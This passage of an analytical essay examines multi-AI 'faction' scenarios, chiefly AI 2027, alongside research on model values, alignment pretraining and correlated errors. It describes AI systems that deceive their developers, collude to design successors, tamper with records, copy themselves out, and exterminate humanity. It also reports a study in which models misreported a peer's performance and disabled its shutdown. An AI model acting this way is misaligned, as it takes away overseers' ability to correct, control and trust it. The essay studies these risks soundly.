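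A third assumption is that people can understand what each faction wants. Orion's Arm explicitly denies this in its textbook entry, which says that lesser minds cannot accurately model greater ones, but the entry then sorts the greater ones into four groups with recognisable motives. Ahonen sees the same tendency in *Hyperion*, where the AI systems form political camps much as people do. Johnny insists that AI systems don't have feuds, but another AI turns out to have murdered him. Characters in these worlds are often wrong, as the citizens of Washington and the Hegemony are for decades or centuries, but a rulebook entry or an AI like Ummon eventually explains everything to the reader. People in a real situation could not rely on getting such an explanation.

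The final assumption is that there is enough room to divide. Eighteen Zoneminds share a planet with only 31 million people left on it, and the losers in Orion's Arm can go to other stars. Division keeps the peace only if no side has aims in another's territory. The Zonemind Beijing meets this condition because it wants to leave, but Zaire wants people dead everywhere, so a partition would only delay the conflict. The same is true of any system that can always use more land and energy, like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Asimov's robots fit the assumption least well. Both factions care about every human being, so neither could accept half the galaxy as a settlement, and the space between the stars only gives them somewhere to hide.

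## AI factions in scenario studies

Analysts who write scenarios with several AI systems have to answer the same questions as novelists. They also claim that their scenarios could happen, or at least that governments should prepare for them, so their assumptions need better support than a novelist's do.

### AI 2027: a pact between two indifferent systems

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next rather than aiming at a particular ending. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy.

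*AI 2027* centres on two invented AI developers, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that does research for the company and may be working against it.

Agent-4 is almost entirely indifferent to what people want, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to how little most people care about what insects want. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 ended up with a messy mix of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, which happens all the time in ordinary research,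 but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself because that helps it get everything else it wants.

In the "race" ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's main task is to design a successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain then uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5. This is a simple form of collusion, since Agent-4 benefits if Agent-5 succeeds.

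The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, has somewhat different goals, which also leave people out. In early 2028, only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two systems agree to support each other's interests against humanity. Each warns its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries respond by giving their AI systems more factories and a larger military role.

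In 2029 the two systems propose to end the arms race by designing a successor together, Consensus-1, that will replace them both. The public believes Consensus-1 will want America, China and everyone else to flourish, but its goals are a compromise between those of its two designers. The countries replace their old systems gradually, under international monitoring. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new system, as well as everything its opponent had. Once the replacement is complete, Consensus-1 has no rival, and the scenario has changed from multipolar to a singleton.

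For a while, people have cures for most diseases, no poverty and a luxurious basic income, although the AI systems have captured their political institutions. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then decides that people are too much of an impediment. It kills most of them within hours with engineered diseases, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. Consensus-1 also breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything it does.

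Consensus-1 behaves much like the indifferent system in the first section that wants land for a computing centre. In 2028 people still have some value to the AI systems, which direct human workers to build the new factories and grow faster by trading with the human economy. By late 2029 only a few niche industries have anything useful to sell. Removing people has also become easy by then, and Consensus-1 delays only because it wants to be almost certain of success. Relative power and the usefulness of people change during the story. The other three inputs hardly change: both sides' AI systems give people a weight of about zero, the agreement between those systems holds, and nobody else builds a rival.

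*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, objects that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without a robust guarantee of Agent-5's goals, and might deliberately underperform to avoid being replaced. In the story, Agent-4 gets this guarantee by learning how its own mind works and rewriting it in a form it can understand. Both the succession and the pact therefore require AI systems to solve the problem of giving a more capable system the goals one intends, which their makers have failed to solve. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can design a treaty-keeping superintelligence today, but expect it to be easy once someone has solved that problem.

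Another objection in the critique is that the pact is implausible because Agent-5 is so much more powerful than its Chinese counterpart. This objection is strongest if Agent-5 could win a war with little loss. If a war would destroy much of what both systems want, even the stronger one has a reason to offer the weaker one something, although perhaps not much.

### An aligned system bargains with an indifferent one

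In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain isolates copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. Even without contact, the copies give the same excuse, that their techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. But they cannot coordinate their answers to detailed follow-up questions, so their lies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

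OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, a system that reasons in plain English. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but people can read its reasoning and notice any substantial plotting. They can also see which training methods produce the goals they intended. By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a successfully aligned superintelligence. The American government has also made OpenBrain's domestic competitors sell it most of their computing power. This has raised OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method, which fails.

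In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to accumulate power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information forever. It regards the Chinese population as an annoyance and asks what Safer-4 will give in exchange for them. Safer-4 replies that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies.

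The two systems divide the resources of space according to their strength, and Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 cares little about the Earth, so Safer-4 may do more or less as it likes there. It may even overthrow the Chinese government, in return for a few percent more of the resources. To enforce the agreement, they design another Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to uphold it, and chips that can run only that system. They present the arrangement to the public as a peace treaty with attractive terms for both countries. Safer-4 reports the real negotiations to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells its government only the cover story.

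In this ending, people survive and nearly all escape poverty. In 2030, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AI systems have planned for years, and free elections follow. Most countries eventually join a world government that the United States obviously controls. People settle the solar system.

In the ending of AI 2027 where humanity survives, an Oversight Committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI systems. The committee might hand that control to Congress and eventually to the public, or use it to end democracy permanently. AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible. Rodriguez and Cox's summary is harsher, describing this ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

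Safer-4 is cooperative, but it mainly promotes the welfare of Americans and their allies. The Chinese do well because Safer-4 and its owners want a democratic China. China's own AI, DeepCent-2, would have sacrificed them for almost any goal. DeepCent-2 is indifferent to people, and Earth is a tiny part of the resources it hopes to control, so it demands little in return for leaving people alive. A hostile system would have demanded more or might have refused.

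In both endings of AI 2027, the Chinese system has much the same attitude, and the American system is the stronger one when they make their deal. Whether people survive therefore depends on the attitude of the leading AI. The scenario does not show what an aligned system could achieve from a weaker position. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not present the endings as equally likely. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they say the slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

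### More rivals, and a longer delay

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the 2027 timeline of the group's earlier scenario and makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. Keeping most other assumptions constant makes the effect of each change easier to see, although the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts more competently and that AI systems are better at persuasion. The alignment assumption matters a good deal because it affects how many trustworthy systems the scenario can contain.

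Elaris Labs, which values its reputation for reliability, produces a system called Elara-3 that looks increasingly trustworthy in tests. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's system, Deep-1, examines the stolen copy and decides to cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of instances of the two systems combine into one organisation, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Their interdependence makes it hard for either system to betray the other.

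The American government then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and points to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts cannot be certain which to believe. The President eventually shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not misaligned, and allows Elara-3 to continue under strict controls. A cooperative AI that detects a rival's deception is therefore of limited use unless people can check its claims independently.

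By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world. In November 2027 it publishes its weights, the numbers that define the model, and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Any government with enough computing power can now run Agent-4, so powerful AI spreads very quickly. The copies all keep the same attitude toward people, because Agent-4 has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals. A faction can therefore expand through governments that each believe they have acquired an AI of their own.

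Elara-3, Agent-4 and DeepCent's system eventually negotiate a deal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Agent-4 and its ally would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while trying to hide the weapons that make them strong. The reader also asked why other countries would sign an agreement without knowing what would enforce it. The objection shows that enforcement becomes much harder when a deal involves more than two parties and some of them are governments that do not know the whole arrangement.

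*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), also by Kokotajlo and his team, describes what they think should happen. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Developers have about a decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. In terms of the five inputs, the plan relies on people enforcing an agreement among themselves early enough to influence the attitudes of later AI systems. In AI 2027, by contrast, enforcement becomes reliable only after AI systems have taken over the negotiations.

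### Scenarios built from a few variables

In a continuous story, each event depends on the one before it, so it is hard to see how changing one assumption would change the outcome. Some analysts therefore start with a few variables and write a scenario for each important combination.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, written for policymakers, starts from two variables. The first is how fast AI progresses. AI systems may take over AI research and quickly become autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress may level off and produce narrower tools. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. The Centre combines these variables with further factors to arrive at five scenarios, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. Each scenario has two endings.

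In the "Plateau" scenario, the endings depend on one very large training run by a fictional company, FrontierAI. If the run disappoints, investors leave and cheap, modest AI tools spread at a pace people can cope with. If it succeeds, another company soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. That model includes safeguards against misuse, but outsiders remove them, and criminals use the altered model for a wave of automated hacking.

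"Big AI" is closer to a world with factions, although the factions are companies. In both of its endings, the United States restricts the most capable downloadable models, and whether people can refuse the companies' terms depends on whether a newcomer can enter the market. In one ending, the European company NimbusAI still trains a competitive model, and customers who dislike the American systems can switch. In the other, nobody catches up with five American companies, which have reportedly divided the market among themselves. The three still operating in Europe press for weaker regulation by threatening to leave.

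The third scenario, "Diplomacy", is about enforcement. Governments cooperate after alarming incidents, which leads either to a stable licensing system dominated by a few companies or to a pause that breaks down as trust erodes. The scenario assumes that AI systems learn to deceive and seek power faster than developers can correct them. It treats this as a general problem with advanced AI, so it does not contrast systems that care about people with systems that do not.

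In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, Inoue borrows her variables from Aristotle, who classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or their own benefit. She applies these variables to the singleton and multipolar scenarios and to an "ecosystem" scenario from the Japanese AI alignment community, in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another.

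| Scenario | Rulers | Good form | Bad form | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy under a philosopher king | Tyranny, possibly extinction | Whether alignment succeeds |
| Multipolar | Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy | Whether rivals coordinate internationally |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity, a well-ordered rule by the many | Mob rule | Whether collective decisions work |

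Inoue considers aristocracy highly improbable, because competition pushes each ruler to pursue its own interest. She finds the ecosystem the most desirable and promising of the three. She argues that AI systems with almost any goals would want to preserve a network they depend on, since its collapse would endanger those goals.

That argument holds only while the systems depend on people. Inoue includes mutual dependence in the definition of the ecosystem scenario but does not explain what would maintain that dependence. In the race ending of AI 2027, people and AI systems depend on each other in 2028, but by 2030 only the people are still dependent. A network of AI systems could also be stable without including people.

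In the paper's abstract, Inoue says it will predict cooperative, dominant or indifferent conduct, but in the body he assigns only types of government. Alignment is considered directly only for the singleton. In the multipolar scenario, competition among the rulers determines how they treat people, and the paper doesn't cover the possibility that one ruler cares about people while another does not. Aristotle's scheme makes such a mixture hard to describe because it gives one label to a whole government. Classifying governments by the number of rulers also fits Bostrom's terms poorly, since his singleton could be a democratic world republic, which Aristotle would have called rule by the many.

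In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) asks whether people would be safer with several AI systems than with one. Wu defines multi-AI competition as a lasting situation in which the systems have different goals, each has only part of the power, and none can destroy or control another. Wu argues that an early leader need not win everything, since the United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945 but did not gain control of the world.

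Wu compares the two situations in three cases:

- In the worst case, AI systems use people as slaves while people are still useful, ignore them afterwards, and eliminate them if they get in the way. A single AI would do the same. With several, one AI might block another's attempt at extermination because it would strengthen a rival.
- In the best case, all the AI systems want to help. Several are still better than one, because a well-meaning AI can misunderstand what people want. It might drug everyone to make them happy, and the others could stop it.
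- In the intermediate case, some AI systems support people and others oppose them or care only partly. People join forces with their supporters, defeat the opponents and try to win over the rest.

Wu concludes that several AI systems are preferable in every case. Much of this conclusion follows from the definition, under which no AI can overpower another. Wu relaxes the definition for groups, since the AI systems in the best case may jointly eliminate one that breaks the rules. A group of indifferent systems could then also eliminate the one AI that protects people, but Wu does not consider such an alliance. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 form a very similar alliance in AI 2027, though they have no protector to eliminate.

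In the worst case, AI systems first exploit people and then treat them with indifference. In the five-input scheme, people become less useful while attitudes stay at zero. Only the intermediate case has a real mixture of attitudes. Wu discusses it in a few paragraphs, using *Transformers* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* as illustrations.

### Tabletop exercises

Another weakness of written scenarios is that one team decides what every party does. Tabletop exercises divide these decisions among players. Each player takes a role, such as a president, an AI system or the head of an AI company, and says what that party does next. A facilitator then decides the outcome. In *Intelligence Rising*, one of the better-known exercises about the future of AI, players lead governments and technology companies.

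Kokotajlo and colleagues ran tabletop exercises while preparing AI 2027. They report that the work forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation. This is plausible, because a plan that depends on a rival doing nothing tends to fail quickly when someone else plays the rival.

A role-playing exercise cannot show what an AI system would want, because someone has to supply its goals. If the organisers set the goals in advance, the system's attitude toward people is fixed before play begins. If the player chooses them, the result partly reflects that player's opinions about AI. Drawing the goals at random and repeating the game would come closest to an experiment, though it would take many sessions to separate the effect of the goals from that of the players. Disagreement among AI systems can appear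 only if at least two people play them, or if one person is willing to play opposing systems. The facilitator similarly influences how powerful the AI systems are. A facilitator who believes that a superintelligence can talk its way past any safeguard will let the AI player succeed at moves that another facilitator would reject.

The players are also human, so they think at the same speed as everyone else in the room and cannot merge with an ally or prove their goals. This would make the pacts in AI 2027 difficult to act out. A player can announce a merger, but the facilitator again decides whether it works.

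### How the studies use the five inputs

The table compares the written studies. "Enforcement" refers to agreements, and "entry" to whether new AI systems can join the contest.

| Study | Attitudes | Relative power | Usefulness of people | Enforcement | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Varies for the American system, fixed for the Chinese one | Changes over time, with America ahead at the deal | Declines over time | Fixed: the AI systems' deals hold | Fixed: closed |
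| AI Futures Project | Differ across systems, then stay fixed | Changes several times | Governments are useful as hosts | Fixed for the merger of two AI systems | Open to copies of Agent-4 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Not a main variable | Varies across companies and states | Changes as agents take over jobs | Varies in "Diplomacy" | Varies in "Big AI" |
| Inoue | Varies for the singleton only | Varies through the number of rulers | Fixed in the ecosystem, otherwise left out | Varies in the multipolar scenario | Left out |
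| Wu | Varies, with a mixture in one case | Fixed: no AI can overpower another | Declines in the worst case | Assumed in the best case | Left out once the competition is stable |

The scenarios differ mostly in who has powerful AI and how quickly it improves. This suits the studies' intended readers, because a government can restrict chips, merge companies or negotiate a treaty, but it has no direct way to choose the attitude of a rival's AI.

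In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance" doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to overpower everyone else. Those of the "extinction" doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence, and those of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without transforming geopolitics. None of these doctrines gives AI factions much of a role. If the first superintelligence wins, the attitudes of later ones hardly matter, and if AI systems remain tools, only the attitudes of their owners matter.

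Many combinations of AI attitudes toward people remain unexplored. If there are two AI systems, one stronger than the other, and each can be hostile, indifferent or cooperative, there are nine combinations. The two endings of AI 2027 cover two of them. In the race ending both systems are indifferent, while in the slowdown ending the stronger one is cooperative and the weaker one indifferent. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario touches on a third, in which the stronger system is indifferent and the weaker one cooperative, because Elara-3 briefly trails a more capable Chinese system.

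Five of the nine combinations include a hostile system. The AI systems in AI 2027 kill people who are in the way, and Inoue's tyrant disregards human interests, but neither is hostile. In Wu's intermediate case, some systems aim to remove humanity, though Wu does not say why. Analysts may leave hostility out because they have no explanation for hatred as simple as the one for indifference, which is that training rewards success at tasks but fails to instil concern for people. As a result, the most detailed accounts of how a hostile AI would deal with indifferent or cooperative ones are still in fiction such as *Reign of Steel*.

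## Why AI systems would differ in attitude, and what would group them

In AI 2027, Agent-4 becomes indifferent to people because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Any developer that trains its systems this way should expect the same result, so this explanation alone predicts that every AI system will be indifferent. For attitudes to differ, something must affect some systems but not others. It could be the developer's intentions, the training data and methods, the system's later experiences, or the changes the system makes to itself. Any of these can also push systems toward the same attitude, which matters if people hope that some AI systems will protect them from the rest.

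### What developers intend

Developers want different things from their systems. A state might build a military system that gives a large weight to its own citizens' welfare and zero or even negative weight to an enemy's. That system would be cooperative toward the citizens and indifferent or hostile toward the enemy, so a single value of w can't describe it.

Some AI companies write a specification or "constitution" that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that such documents don't settle. They took more than 3,000 values that Anthropic's model Claude had expressed in ordinary use, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to face the board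 wants a paragraph claiming, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also drew up a scale for each request and scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

In more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. The disagreements depended partly on which company made the model. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. On some other values, such as social equity, the pattern was more mixed.

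Not all of these differences come from developers' intentions. When OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, a majority of three AI judges found that all five answers violated OpenAI's own specification in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent when the models largely agreed. Zhang and colleagues trace such cases to principles that contradict each other or can be read in several ways. Two companies that wanted the same behaviour could therefore end up with different systems, because their training would resolve these unclear cases differently.

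The scenarios are designed to produce disagreement, so the totals overstate how often the models differ in everyday use. Most of the conflicting values are also respectable. A system that prefers efficiency and one that prefers emotional depth could both be cooperative and still disagree about what helps people, much as the Giskardians and Calvinians do in the later *Foundation* novels.

### What models read about AI

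Training may also fail to give a system the attitude its developer intended. In AI 2027, the same company ends up with either an indifferent system or a cooperative one, depending mainly on its training methods.

Training data is a less obvious influence. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Developers then teach it to behave as an assistant, in a stage called post-training. The web pages include novels about murderous machines and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers, so a model may learn that AIs behave this way.

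In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four models on data that differed in its coverage of AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including passages about evil machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other text. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems in risky situations behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Some of these documents were written as research papers or news articles, others as science fiction or film plots.

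Each model then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant. Every question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. The misaligned action would help with a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In a question based on AI 2027, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

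| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make models worse, since the filtered model did better on both sets of questions. Good examples helped far more than the filter did, even in situations the documents had not covered. Extra bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising the rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones.

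All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so reading about hostile AI does not necessarily make a model hostile. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

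The experiment has several limits. The models chose between two written options and could not act on their choice. They have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and each condition had only one training run. The aligned option also often means deferring to the developers or being honest with them, so a good score is weak evidence of how much weight a system gives to human welfare.

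Even so, the results suggest that training data can make AI systems' attitudes more alike or more different. Companies collect much of the same web text, which exposes all their models to the same stories about AI. But a single developer can offset this with a small change to its own training data. The good examples made up only about 1 percent of the text, and adding them only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well after post-training as including them throughout.

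### Experience and self-modification

Two copies of one model can develop different attitudes after training. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated who was to blame in moral dilemmas, and those that changed their verdict took up values that only their opponent had mentioned at first. Such changes normally end with the conversation, because talking to a model does not alter its weights. They can last longer if the system keeps a memory of past interactions and consults it before each new task.

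Experience can also change an AI's conduct without changing its attitude. In *Reign of Steel*, Tranquillity sides with humanity after years of watching how the Zoneminds treat Luna. It may only have learned more about the Zoneminds, and care no more about people than before.

Copies of a model may act differently even if none of them has been changed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, so a copy working in Chinese might decide a case differently from one working in English.

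If AI systems protect their goals from change, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected, self-modification would preserve existing differences in attitude. An indifferent system would remain indifferent no matter how much it learned about people.

Attitudes could still change by accident if a system cannot reliably transfer its goals to a new design, or when it resolves conflicting tendencies. Suppose training leaves a system with a strong drive to do research and a weak concern for people. One copy might treat the concern as one of its values and strengthen it, while another might treat it as a leftover from training and delete it. The two copies would then have different values of w, despite starting with the same one. A system might also change its goals deliberately as part of a bargain, as in Bostrom's suggestion about promises. Competition may favour some attitudes over others, however systems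 change themselves.

### Whether current models are converging

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made decisions in 3,000 real-life dilemmas, and the value profiles behind those decisions had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, wherever they came from. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Zhang and colleagues can both be right, because they measure different things. A correlation close to 1 means that two models give each value much the same relative weight overall, while Zhang and colleagues searched for individual requests on which models split. Two people who rank their values in the same order can still disagree about a hard case, especially one written to divide them.

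AI systems may differ less in their values as they become more capable. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the most capable models have concentrated and stable value profiles, while smaller or less mature models have more scattered ones. The profiles still shift from one release of a model family to the next. If this pattern continues, the strongest AI systems of a given period could resemble one another more than today's weaker ones do, but the next generation might not keep the same values.

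All of these studies measure what models write, which is an unreliable guide to their goals. *Knowing But Not Doing* also reports that the values models declare in a questionnaire only weakly match the ones they express in dilemmas, and that the same was true of its human participants. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), a model expressed inconsistent values across different uses. A system may also hide its goals, so near-perfect agreement among ten systems could mean that they share the same values or that they have all learned what a good answer looks like.

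### What could hold a faction together

Copying is the simplest basis for a faction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI software is easy to duplicate, so one expensive training run can supply millions of agents. Copies start with the same attitude and can predict one another well, as the copies of Agent-4 do. They may still become rivals. Copies whose goal is to see a theorem proved are allies, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two that need the last working computer will compete for it. Copies may also receive opposing instructions, for instance if two armies buy the same model.

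Similar goals can be misleading in much the same way. Berlin and Mexico City in *Reign of Steel* both want people dead but disagree about what should happen to the forests. Two indifferent systems that each want more land have similar goals, which gives them a reason to fight. Even agents that fully share a goal can fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and they call it conflict when the agents have different goals. Two cooperative systems fighting the same epidemic could miscoordinate if one sealed off a city while the other evacuated it.

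One owner can direct systems with quite different attitudes, as long as they obey. Ownership can also divide systems that care about people. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents aligned with different actors can still come into conflict if those actors' interests diverge. In a war, two cooperative systems could fight on opposite sides, each protecting its own population. If systems don't obey their owner, common ownership may even help them form a faction against it, as it does with Agent-4 and Agent-5.

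A bargain can unite systems that have little else in common, such as the cooperative Safer-4 and the indifferent DeepCent-2. It lasts only while each party either cannot break it or expects to gain more by keeping it.

AI systems might also side with each other over people simply because they are AI systems, despite their differences. In their 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues looked for this behaviour in eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave a model an ordinary task, such as grading another model's work or moving files off a server. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. The model had information about its past dealings with the other model, but nobody asked it to protect that model.

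All eight models sometimes protected the peer anyway. Some misreported its performance, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied it to another server. They protected peers that had been cooperative more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, but also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

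*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, covered five of the models and mostly confirmed the direction of the effect, though some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. This counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems, but it does not show equal concern for people, because losing a job and being shut down are different harms.

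If more powerful systems behaved in the same way, factions might form among systems and people who had worked together. An owner would still have a problem, because the models put their colleagues ahead of their instructions. More training may not remove this tendency. The replicators followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of post-training. The combined rate of misaligned behaviour barely changed, from 16.3 to 15.1 percent, but the model copied its peer to safety less often and more often pretended to comply while it believed that someone was watching.

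About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked, which is not hostility toward people.

### Five systems and a shared flaw

If attitudes varied independently, having more AI systems would offer some protection. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number increases, assuming the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. They recommend keeping a variety of misaligned systems in competition so that people can ally with whichever are friendliest.

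Suppose there are five systems, each with a 0.2 probability of being hostile. If they are independent, the probability that all five are hostile is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, and the probability that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. With ten systems, the first probability falls to about one in ten million and the second rises to 0.89. Adding systems therefore makes it very likely that at least one is hostile and almost certain that at least one is not, though that one may be indifferent.

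If there is also a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes every system hostile, the probability that all five are hostile becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or about 0.10, some 300 times higher than before. With a hundred systems it would still be about 0.10, because the flaw would affect the new ones too.

The flaw also raises the probability that each system is hostile, from 0.20 to 0.28. The last row of the table removes this effect by lowering the other risks until that probability is 0.20 again.

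| Assumption | Any given system is hostile | All five are hostile | At least one is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| Shared flaw added | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Shared flaw, same individual risk | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If each system's chance of being hostile stays the same, a shared flaw makes it far more likely that all of them are hostile and less likely that at least one is. This reduces the danger if one hostile system would be enough to kill everyone, but greatly increases it if people depend on some systems to restrain the others.

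The protection is also weak when each system is likely to be harmful. If ordinary training has a 0.9 probability of leaving a system indifferent, the probability that all five are indifferent is 0.59, even if they are independent.

Nobody knows how strongly the attitudes of future AI systems would be correlated, but the mistakes of current ones clearly are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The models' correlation was almost the same when questions whose answers they might already have seen were removed.

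Better models do not seem to solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than inaccurate ones did. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

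Correlated errors can make a group of models less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often did not select it.

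A legal mistake is not evidence of a system's attitude toward people, but the causes of shared mistakes could also affect attitudes. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar base models, because few companies can afford to build one. These models train on overlapping data and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by changing a small part of the training text, so overlapping data is a plausible source of a shared flaw.

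Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect lasting variety. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually halt, and from this they conclude that nobody can fully align a sufficiently general AI system with people or with other AI systems. But the halting result only rules out a method that works for every possible program, so it may still be possible to know how particular programs will behave. The result also does not show that AI systems will behave independently of one another, because two copies of an unpredictable program will do the same thing if they receive the same input.

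They doubt that AI systems will develop ambitions to harm people, because these systems have no evolved need to survive or gather resources. But instrumental convergence does not depend on an evolved need.

### The debate experiment

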